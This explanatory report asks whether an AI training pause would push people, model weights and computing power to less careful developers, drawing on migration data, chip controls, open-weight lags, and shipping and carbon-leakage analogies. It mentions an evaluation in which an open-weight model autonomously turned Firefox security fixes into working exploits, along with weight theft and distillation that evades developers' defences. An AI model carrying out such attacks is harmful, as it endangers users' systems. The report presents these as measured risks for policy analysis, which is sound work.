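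More of the pull came from within the country. Nearly 34 percent of the offers to stem-cell scientists were for jobs in California, compared with 11 percent of the offers to the other scientists, although the state's new institute hadn't yet awarded any grants. Levine said in Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush* that most scientists would rather stay in the country if they could. When he asked laboratory heads for the most important factor in a move, 37 percent chose a strong network of collaborators and only 15 percent chose state funding.

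Later evidence also suggests that scientists in the field mostly adapted rather than leaving. Changes in the law had a small but noticeable effect on where scientists moved between 1998 and 2008, and most of the research was done in supportive states. American output in the field at first fell well below what it would otherwise have been, but Furman, Murray and Stern found that this shortfall shrank in later years and that work with foreign collaborators didn't decline in the long term.

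If AI researchers behave the same way, a pause at one Californian company would mostly send them to other companies nearby, and fewer would move abroad in response to a national pause. They may be more willing to emigrate if the pay is high enough, but they would still need colleagues and a lot of computing power when they arrived.

### How China undid the sale of Manus

Governments can also make it harder for a whole company to leave. The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect developed Manus, an AI agent, which is a program that carries out tasks such as market research on its own. After raising $75 million in a 2025 round led by the American investor Benchmark, the company closed its offices in China, laid off staff there and re-incorporated in Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). The move allowed it to avoid American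 restrictions on investment in Chinese AI.

Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities soon began an investigation and later ordered Meta to undo the purchase, citing national security. By June 2026 Meta had shut Manus's staff out of its internal data systems (*Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, The Business Times, 2026). In August Manus announced that it would be independent again and that some users might lose their data (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

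Moving to Singapore therefore didn't put Manus beyond China's reach. Meta sells a lot of advertising to Chinese businesses, which probably made it expensive to ignore the order. A government with less leverage over Meta might have failed, and even China reversed only the sale. Manus stayed in Singapore, and no order can remove what Meta's engineers learned while the two companies worked together.

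China was trying to keep talent and technology away from an American rival, not to enforce a safety rule. But a government could use similar powers to stop researchers from moving to a less careful country or, just as easily, from leaving a careless one.

### When staff enforce a promise

So far, departures have been a problem for a company or government that wanted to hold something back, but staff can also put pressure on a company that isn't careful enough. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and posted his reasons on X. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). The post had 104 million views by the next day.

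Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company didn't yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). His reply may have done as much as the resignation to make people take the criticism seriously, because he still worked there.

Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published the essay that committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. The timing suggests public pressure may have helped, but Amodei was also responding to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and such detailed plans had probably taken more than four days to prepare. Losing one researcher out of thousands can't have slowed Anthropic much. If Coxon's departure had an effect, it was mainly because so many potential recruits, customers and officials heard about it.

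A company can also dismiss people who talk to outsiders. By 2 October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*). A week later they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. OpenAI responded publicly that the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals weren't about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

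The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

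Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said exactly what the researchers shared. Both accounts could be partly true, if the three broke a rule on confidentiality while doing work the company had asked for. Whatever the reason, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, which would make broken promises harder to detect. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers to officials or to their managers, but it doesn't cover conversations with a private evaluator such as METR.

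These three also had much less bargaining power than OpenAI's staff had in 2023. A company can't train models without most of its researchers, but it can keep selling them without three members of its safety staff. They could probably find other jobs easily, but that gave OpenAI little reason to keep them.

### Whether careful staff should stay or go

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many people take his advice, companies will find it harder to hire, and they may become more careful to win people back. But they may also replace those who leave with people who object less. The economist Albert Hirschman warned in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the customers or members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and so stop complaining from inside.

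Suppose a company would gain £30 million by breaking a promise, and 20 of its researchers would resign if it did. Replacing each one costs £2 million. The company keeps the promise, because breaking it would cost £40 million. Now suppose that eight of the 20 had already left over an earlier dispute and the company had replaced them with people who don't care about the promise. Only 12 would now resign, at a cost of £24 million, so the company breaks the promise. The earlier resignations cost the company £16 million, but they left too few objectors to deter it.

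OpenAI's experience in 2024 supports both sides. Former employees quickly got the company to drop its harsh exit terms, though OpenAI gave up little by doing so. But the resignations of the Superalignment team's leaders didn't secure the computing power OpenAI had promised the team.

Where staff go after they leave also matters. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over its approach to safety, and their company has since put pressure on OpenAI to adopt better practices. But it has also become another competitor developing AI quickly. If the next group joined METR or a regulator instead, they would strengthen outside checks without creating a new developer. They would earn less, though, and would no longer see what the company was doing day to day.

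Staff could keep working at their company but agree in advance to resign together if it broke a particular promise, much as OpenAI's employees threatened to resign together in 2023. The company would then have to consider the risk of losing all of them. But such a threat would be harder to organise than the one in 2023. OpenAI's employees had jobs waiting at Microsoft, and by demanding Altman's return they were also protecting the value of their shares. Employees who threatened to leave over an abandoned pause would be putting their shares at risk.

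## Whether model weights and computing power can move

A researcher who resigns over a pause takes her knowledge with her, but she can't continue the work without model weights to build on and chips for training. Once a copy of the weights leaves the developer's control, nobody can recall it. Chips mostly stay where they are, though their owner may rent them to a customer on another continent.

### How weights leave a company

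Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did so on 4 November 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) rated the most capable open-weight model at the time. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the weights consist of about 3 trillion numbers. If each number takes up half a byte, the file is 1.5 terabytes, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second can download it in 20 minutes. Running the model is harder, because just holding the file in memory would take 19 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

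Publishing a model's weights can make up for a developer's lack of chips. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand. Once the weights were public, other organisations could run K3 on their own machines, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

A developer can delay releasing a model's weights but can't reverse the release. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then released them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If Z.ai later found a new danger in the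 model, it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

Weights can also be stolen. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about how to prevent this. A thief benefits from everything the developer spent on data, chips and research, and needs only the model's design and enough chips to run it. The developer can keep the weights on a few guarded machines, and the large size of the file makes an unauthorised transfer easier to notice.

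*Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes RAND's five levels of security. A company at level one can stop only amateurs, one at level three can withstand criminal gangs and disloyal staff, and one at level five can withstand a state that has made stealing its model weights a top priority. The speaker guessed that most leading companies were finishing level two and approaching level three, and that a few might have started on level four. This is only an informed guess, because companies don't publish their security levels.

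RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. The models were Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and one of Mistral's in January 2024. In both cases the developer had given copies to selected outsiders, and someone passed one on. A company that wants to keep its weights private therefore has to guard against leaks by partners as well as theft by hackers.

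Some partners have a right to use a developer's weights. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, under terms the two companies announced in October 2025. If OpenAI stopped training, Microsoft could keep running and selling the existing ones, but it would have to build the next model itself.

### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer can also copy much of what a model does without seeing its weights. In distillation, the developer sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer still needs chips and a fairly good model to start from, and the result is an imitation, but distillation lets it skip some of the expensive work of finding out what good answers look like.

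On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word) from these models since at least late 2024. It describes a grey market of intermediaries that hide who is using the models, and teams of developers who share subscriptions bought in bulk. The agencies say distillation is the core of the companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

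The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry instead said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The agencies themselves accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, and the dispute is about secret, large-scale use that breaks the American companies' terms.

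Moonshot had already said that K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's design. The commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that Moonshot improved on K3 with K3.1 Pro after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. That is evidence against the strongest version of the accusation, that Chinese developers can't advance without answers from American models. It is weaker evidence about K3 itself, because K3.1 Pro was trained further from K3 and would have inherited whatever K3 had learned from American models.

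There are also reasons to be cautious about parts of the accusation. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Raschka dates Fable 5's release to around 9 June 2026. Anthropic had to withdraw it three days later for nearly three weeks, and Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July, so Moonshot could have collected Fable 5's answers for only about three weeks. That may be long enough to improve a model late in its training, but most of K3's abilities must have come from somewhere else.

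Distillation probably helps Chinese developers substantially, then, though outsiders can't say how much.

### How good the best open-weight model is

During a pause, anyone can build on the best open-weight model, including former staff and developers who made no commitment. Researchers measure how far that model trails the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

Raschka counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. The research group Epoch AI makes a similar comparison and collects its results in *Open-weight models*. One of them, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only hacking and computer defence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own tests of those skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*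 A broader study, *How far behind are open models?*, combines 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

| Source | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, on the day of Kimi K3.1 Pro's release | 64 days |
| Raschka | The same model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
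| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |

Much of the difference comes from when people measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 only because 29 days passed. Epoch AI's October figure also includes the roughly seven weeks that had passed since Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and it came too early to include Kimi K3.1 Pro. In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 in cybersecurity, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), but they warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

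Private test questions are probably a better guide than public ones to how a model will handle unfamiliar work, because developers can prepare a model for public questions or include them in its training data by accident. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own offices, the closed models did best on well-defined work such as coding, but the open-weight models struggled even with that. An organisation that switched to an open-weight model might therefore lose more than three months of progress.

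All these figures also start from the day a closed model became public. The lag behind companies' private models is longer, by an amount outsiders usually can't know. Anthropic, for example, had its Mythos models in February 2026 but announced the first of them only in April.

For some dangers, though, an open-weight model's lag behind closed models matters less than what it can already do. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into attacks on people who hadn't yet received them. In a sealed test environment and with no human help, it succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each, but not against Chrome (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*). By then the best closed models scored 171 in cybersecurity, well above GLM-5.3's 160, but their lead didn't protect Firefox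 users from GLM-5.3.

### How long a pause could last before others catch up

Suppose every closed developer had stopped at the level of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. The open-weight releases that Raschka picks out were 64 to 175 days behind closed models when they came out. If the next ones lag by similar amounts, a model as good as Fable 5.2 will become available for anyone to download between mid-January and early May 2027. Anthropic's delay of six weeks or more fits within even the 64-day lag, but a one-year pause would be more than twice as long as the 175-day lag.

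Amodei would let democracies slow down only for as long as their lead lasts, and he puts that lead at six to twelve months. Public measurements put it lower, at 93 days (Raschka) and four months (Epoch AI). These figures are compatible with Amodei's if American companies are several months further ahead than their public models show, or if benchmarks overstate how capable Chinese models are, and there is some evidence for both. Still, anyone planning a long pause based on a twelve-month lead should first explain why the public measurements are so much lower.

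Followers that depend on distillation might also slow down. If a third of their speed comes from the answers of American models, without those answers they would need four and a half months to cover a gap that now takes them three.

But a pause in training doesn't stop rivals from learning from the answers of models already on sale. Anthropic kept selling its existing models during its delay, so a rival that could get around its defences could keep learning from them. To slow followers down, a company has to hold back the finished model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or get much better at detecting who is querying its models. Even then, an openly available model with similar skills arrived about five months after Mythos was announced, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026).

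When an open-weight model catches up, every developer with enough chips gets it on the same day, and there is nobody to negotiate with about what they do next. A government or the other companies could at least negotiate with a single closed competitor that caught up. The United States could forbid American companies to publish weights, but that would probably have little effect on the lag, because the best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was already about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

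### Who makes and owns the chips

A copied model is useless without chips to run it, and training its successor takes far more of them. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies use, and Google designs its own with the chipmaker Broadcom. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three companies, two of them South Korean, supply almost all the specialised memory that AI chips need. A developer that can't buy these chips can't quickly start making its own, because a new factory takes years to build and needs ASML's machines.

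Ownership of chips is also concentrated. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta own huge numbers of them, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of what they use, some of it from competitors. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and sells Gemini, which competes with Claude.

Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. This gap is much larger than a three-month difference in model quality would suggest. Chinese developers seem to make up for some of it with efficient methods and perhaps distillation. The figures count chips by where they are, which isn't always where their users are.

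The amount of new AI computing power delivered each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. If that continued for long enough, about half of all AI computing power would be less than nine months old. A rival that wants to grow while another company pauses therefore has less need for the pausing company's old chips, because it can take that company's place in the queue for new ones.

### US chip controls and the ways around them

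The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. In January 2026, the Commerce Department loosened them by allowing officials to approve sales of Nvidia's H200, which had been blocked, case by case. The newer and faster Blackwell chips remained off limits. Chinese officials have at times discouraged companies from buying permitted Nvidia chips, to help domestic suppliers such as Huawei.

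The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers got between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its best guess. xAI had more than that, about 200,000, at a single site in Memphis the following year. Smuggled chips also tend to arrive in small batches, while a large training run needs tens of thousands connected to each other in one place.

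Renting chips is easier than importing them, because the US export rules mainly cover shipments, and a Chinese company that uses a chip over the internet usually hasn't imported anything. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons or military intelligence, but the warning doesn't cover most commercial training. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would give the department power over remote access as well.

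The Wall Street Journal described one such rental in 2025. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each with a suitcase holding 15 hard drives of training data. Their company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. They trained a model there and flew home with its weights.

If each server held eight chips, as is common, the company had about 2,400 chips. That is enough to train a useful model but far too few to match the largest American training runs. Bigger clusters are harder to rent discreetly, because few sites have them and their owners want to keep buying from Nvidia. To enforce a pause, a government could require those owners to report any customer who uses more than a set amount of computing power, as banks report large cash deposits.

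American companies are also building abroad. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as an early customer. A large cluster there gives the Emirati government a say in who can train on it. If that government didn't support an American pause, the cluster could become an outside option for companies that wanted to keep training. Washington would still have a lot of influence, because the campus needs export licences to get new chips and would fall behind within a few years if it couldn't get them.

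### What happens to a pausing company's chips

In the earlier example of a cancelled training run, rivals rented the idle chips and did much of the training themselves. In practice, they would usually need the pausing company's cooperation to do this.

AI companies tend to reserve chips for several years under take-or-pay contracts, which means they owe the money whether or not they use the chips. CoreWeave, which rents chips to AI developers, told investors before it went public in 2025 that nearly all its revenue came from such commitments. While the customer keeps paying, the owner can't rent the same chips to a competitor.

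Suppose a company has reserved 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each. Leaving them idle during a six-week pause would cost it about $200 million in rent. It could try to sublet them if its contract allowed, but the terms of the largest contracts are mostly secret. Some smaller marketplaces, such as San Francisco Compute, let buyers resell time they don't need. If the company found a tenant for all of them at $1.50 an hour each, it would recover about $150 million, but it would also know whose training it was making possible. A company that paused because it feared the technology could refuse to sublet to another frontier developer, so skeptics could learn a lot about its motives from its choice of tenant.

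Most companies would have better uses for the chips. They could answer more customers' questions, which earns money immediately, and Moonshot's trouble with K3 shows how quickly demand can exceed supply. They could also use the chips for safety research or monitoring. A short pause therefore sets a company back less than the lost training time suggests. The risk is that the company moves the chips to other research that speeds up its next model. The leakage would then happen inside the company, where outsiders are unlikely to notice it.

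Computing capacity has moved between AI companies several times since 2025, though for commercial reasons in the best-known cases. In early 2025 Microsoft reportedly declined an option to buy about $12 billion of extra capacity from CoreWeave, and OpenAI took it. Around the same time, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had dropped plans for about two gigawatts of data centres in the United States and Europe, and that Google and Meta had taken over some of the space. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Oracle had abandoned a plan to expand their site in Abilene, Texas, and that Meta was considering the space.

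In each case the company gave up capacity it had planned to use later, and none handed over a working cluster mid-contract. A six-week pause should therefore free very little capacity for rivals. A pause of a year or more could free a great deal, as options lapse and the company stops signing new leases.

Even then, a rival can't always use the computing power that becomes available. Software written for Nvidia's chips needs a lot of work before it runs well on Google's or Amazon's. If a rival is short of electricity or engineers rather than chips, someone else's spare capacity won't speed it up much.

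### Which input is hardest to move

Computing power is the hardest input to move in the quantities that frontier training needs. People are the next hardest, since most can change employers within months but tend to stay near others in their field. Weights are the easiest, provided someone with a copy decides to release them.

A developer can keep private weights on a few guarded servers, but it can't do the same with research ideas. A later RAND report points out that such ideas also exist in documents, conversations and people's memories, which makes them harder to protect. Rivals may therefore learn a company's best methods well before they get its best model.

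The ranking suggests that anyone who wants to enforce restraint should focus on large clusters, because there are few of them and their owners can't hide or relocate them during a pause. It also suggests that security at the leading companies can't preserve a lead for long while other developers publish models only a few months behind.

The ranking would change if records from data centres in South-East Asia showed that Chinese companies had trained their leading models mostly on rented foreign chips, or if a rival took over a pausing company's working cluster within weeks. Either would show that access to computing power moves far more easily than the chips themselves. OpenAI has kept its largest planned run on hold since August 2026, so a record of who has since used the chips meant for it would be the most direct test so far. Better training methods could also make the question less important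 by letting a developer reach the frontier with a cluster small enough to hide.

Weights could also become harder to move. Moonshot and Z.ai publish theirs partly for commercial reasons, and they might stop if they took the lead or if their government told them to. American companies might also learn to block distillation. If the lag behind the leading companies then grew from a few months to more than a year, private weights would be much better guarded than they are now, and those companies could pause for considerably longer without losing their lead.

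## How much shipping and carbon emission moved to places with weaker rules

Shipping and heavy industry have faced uneven rules for decades, so researchers have been able to measure how much activity moved to places with weaker ones. For AI, people mostly have to guess, but the two industries resemble different parts of it. An owner can change a ship's nationality with some paperwork, much as a developer can send a model's weights to another continent in minutes. A steelworks, like a data centre, stays where its owner built it.

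### Flags of convenience

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country must make sure the ship meets national and international rules. Global Financial Integrity, a Washington research group, explains that open registries accept ships from foreign owners, and that the countries running them tend to have weak labour and environmental laws. A ship registered this way flies a flag of convenience. Registries earn fees from each ship, so they have a reason to require little of owners.

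Shipowners have used this freedom widely. In January 2025, Greeks controlled 5,124 ships, but only 562 flew the Greek flag, according to To Vima. In January 2026, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together had about 45 percent of the world fleet's carrying capacity, based on figures in UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* puts the share of the ten largest open registries at 55 percent.

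Shipping standards have not collapsed, even though owners can register their ships in countries with lax rules. In *Flagging Standards*, DeSombre (2006) found that governments, international organisations and private groups could together offset the savings from a lax flag by shutting substandard ships out of the benefits of world trade. Ports can detain these ships, insurers can refuse to cover them, and oil companies can decline to hire them. Dockworkers' unions have also put pressure on ships where crews are treated badly.

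Suppose registering a ship under a lax flag saves its owner $300,000 a year in wages and maintenance. Ports detain the ship once every two years on average, and each detention costs $400,000 in repairs and lost business. That averages $200,000 a year, so the owner still saves $100,000 a year under the lax flag. If oil companies also avoid the ship and it loses another $250,000 a year, the owner does better under a stricter flag. Registries that want to keep such owners then have to raise their standards, but only as far as ports and customers demand. DeSombre asks in one chapter whether registries are "racing to the middle".

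### How port inspection works

Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, 27 countries in Europe and the North Atlantic, including Canada, inspect foreign ships in their ports.

1. A shared database gives each ship a risk profile, based on its age, type, flag, operator and past inspections. Riskier ships come up for inspection more often.
2. When a ship that is due for inspection calls at a port, an officer goes aboard, checks its certificates and looks at its general condition. If something seems badly wrong, the officer examines the ship in more detail.
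3. The officer records any faults and tells the ship when to fix them. If a fault is dangerous, the port detains the ship until somebody repairs it.
4. After repeated detentions, the members can ban the ship from all their ports.
5. Each detention also counts against the ship's flag for three years. A flag with a bad record raises the risk profile of every ship that flies it.

In 2025 officers inspected ships 16,474 times and found faults in 60 percent of inspections, according to the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). They detained ships 688 times (4.18 percent of inspections), and the members banned 19 ships. The detention rate was 2.94 percent in 2020 and has stayed near 4 percent since 2022. The organisation found no single cause for the increase.

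The Paris MoU sorts flags with at least 30 inspections over three years into white, grey and black lists. The table shows some results for 2023 to 2025.

| Flag | List | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | White | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% |
| Greece | White | 544 | 15 | 2.8% |
| Marshall Islands | White | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | White | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
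| Panama | White | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Comoros | Black | 254 | 59 | 23.2% |
| Cameroon | Black | 138 | 44 | 31.9% |

The three giant open registries do worse than Denmark but far better than Cameroon, which fits DeSombre's account. The inspected ships aren't a fair sample of all ships, because inspectors look for risky ones, and the rates can't show what standards would have been without inspections. Panama's recent conduct is more direct evidence that registries care about exclusion. Lloyd's List reported that Panama had been on the grey list in an earlier ranking, that its registry had removed suspect tankers and imposed age limits, and that its fleet had shrunk by 1.9 percent. Panama is now on the white list, though about 30 more detentions would have put it back on the grey list.

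The Paris MoU also ranks the private firms that survey ships on behalf of flag countries, and says the quality of some has declined. A similar ranking might help with AI evaluators, whose independence critics already question.

### What inspections miss

The condition of ships may have improved while their owners became harder to hold liable. Inspectors can check a ship's safety equipment, but they can't tell who will pay after an accident. Vuillemey, an economist, shows that shipping firms have increasingly split their fleets into companies that own one ship each and hide the ultimate owner. If a ship worth $30 million causes $500 million of damage, a company that owns nothing else can't pay for most of it. Some owners also switch flags for a ship's last voyage to the breaking yard. Vuillemey concludes that avoiding responsibility is a dominant motive for these arrangements.

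Ships can also avoid inspection completely. The shadow fleet consists of tankers, many of them old, that carry oil from countries under sanctions, such as Russia and Iran. The other Paris members suspended Russia in May 2022, so a tanker can load in a Russian port on the Baltic, pass Denmark and unload in Asia without calling at any port where Paris inspectors work. Some of these ships fly false flags, meaning they claim a registration they don't have. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, is preparing guidelines on registration partly for this reason, but they won't be mandatory, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025).

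In the earlier example, a tanker that never visits an inspected port avoids the $200,000 a year that detentions cost. If its customers don't care about its condition either, the lax flag saves the full $300,000. Sanctions are part of the reason these customers need such ships. Shutting out a large group of ships at once can therefore give those ships enough business to support a separate market, with its own insurers and registries.

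### How economists measure carbon leakage

Carbon leakage is the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut in the countries that have the policy.

Suppose a carbon price leads European steelmakers to cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 5 million tonnes, 3 million by using cleaner furnaces and 2 million by making less steel. Foreign mills replace 600,000 tonnes of the lost steel and emit 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne they make, so their emissions rise by 1.5 million tonnes. Leakage, the foreign increase divided by the European cut, is 1.5/5, or 30 percent. Without the cleaner furnaces, the European cut would have been only 2 million tonnes, and leakage would have been 1.5/2, or 75 percent. Leakage is lower when companies can comply without producing less, which is one reason to expect less leakage from a rule requiring AI companies to add safeguards than from a pause.

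This ratio already accounts for the foreign mills being dirtier, so it corresponds to λ*m* in the earlier formula rather than λ. Leakage can also occur without factories moving. If Europe burns less coal and gas, their world price falls and other countries burn more. But cleaner technology developed in Europe can also spread and cut emissions elsewhere.

Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected 310 forecasts from 25 modelling studies. In these forecasts, leakage averaged 14 percent without a charge on imports and 6 percent with one. After accounting for other differences between the scenarios, they found that the charge reduced leakage by 6 percentage points. The published version, *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage* (2014), adds that charges work best if they cover all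 sectors and refund the carbon cost of exports.

A newer review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), found a higher average forecast of leakage, 27 percent, with a range from −8 to 90 percent. Forecasts fell by nearly 5 percentage points for every extra tenth of world emissions that a policy covered. In one model, leakage through trade fell from 28 percent to 3 percent if China joined the EU's efforts. Who joins an AI safety commitment may likewise matter more than how strict its terms are.

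### What happened under Europe's carbon market

Since 2005 the EU has required power stations and large factories to hold a tradable permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and it limits the number of permits. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, tested whether industries that faced higher costs under this system began to import more, measured in money and in the carbon emitted to make the goods. Using four measures of how strict the policy was, they found no evidence of leakage. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2019), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, studied companies that already had sites abroad and concluded that modest differences in carbon prices don't make them shift emissions.

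Free permits probably explain much of this. At €75 a tonne, a steelworks that emits a million tonnes a year would owe €75 million, but only €7.5 million if it got 90 percent of its permits free. Suppose moving abroad would cost it the equivalent of €50 million a year in construction, transport and lost customers. It would leave if it had to buy every permit, but stay if it got most of them free. It would still have a reason to cut emissions, because each tonne it cut would mean one less permit to buy or one more to sell.

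The EU was generous with these permits. The Dutch consultancy CE Delft calculated that the sectors the EU considered at risk of leakage produced 95 percent of industrial emissions, and that more realistic assumptions would have reduced this to 10 percent. Permits were also cheap, costing less than €10 in most years from 2012 to 2017. Some companies could also pass the cost on to customers.

The studies mostly show that a mild policy caused little leakage. They also cover less than the models do, because data on trade or individual firms can't capture how cheaper fuel affects the rest of the world.

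The results look worse for new investment than for existing trade. Chen and colleagues pooled four studies and found that carbon markets pushed investment elsewhere, especially in industries that can move easily. A 2019 study by aus dem Moore, Grosskurth and Themann estimated that the EU carbon market raised regulated manufacturers' assets by 12.1 percent on average, but by only 2.1 percent in one group of multinationals. Those multinationals stayed, but they seem to have put less of their growth into Europe.

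Even a low carbon price can cause leakage if moving is easy. In China's regional pilot markets, permits cost only about $5 a tonne, yet Chen and colleagues report that regulated firms shifted emissions to sister companies outside the pilot areas. In Tokyo, by contrast, companies also cut emissions at sites the rules didn't cover.

Electricity crosses borders more easily than steel, because a power company can import it over existing wires. In models, leakage from California's carbon market is about 45 percent. Studies of actual electricity trade between American states found a small rise in coal power outside the regulated areas and an uncertain, possibly larger rise in power from other sources. Much of the power imported into the north-eastern states came from fairly efficient gas plants, which limited the increase in emissions.

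### The EU's border charge

The EU is gradually replacing free permits with a charge on imports, called the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. It has applied since January 2026 to goods such as steel, aluminium and cement. Anyone who imports at least 50 tonnes of covered goods a year must report the emissions from making them and buy certificates to match, according to ICAP, an international forum on carbon markets. The certificate price follows the EU permit price. EPA Ireland's *CBAM Certificates* lists it at €75.36 a tonne of emissions for the first quarter of 2026.

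The charge is still small because European producers lost only 2.5 percent of their free permits in 2026, and importers get a deduction matching the free permits that producers still receive. If the benchmark for free permits is 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, an importer can deduct 1.95 tonnes. For each tonne of steel, the importer would then pay less than €4 in certificates if the foreign mill emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide to make it, and about €79 if the mill emitted 3 tonnes.

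Importers have not yet paid the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM). Certificates go on sale in February 2027, and importers have until 30 September that year to hand in those for 2026 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). But importers know they will have to pay, so the charge could already have affected what they buy.

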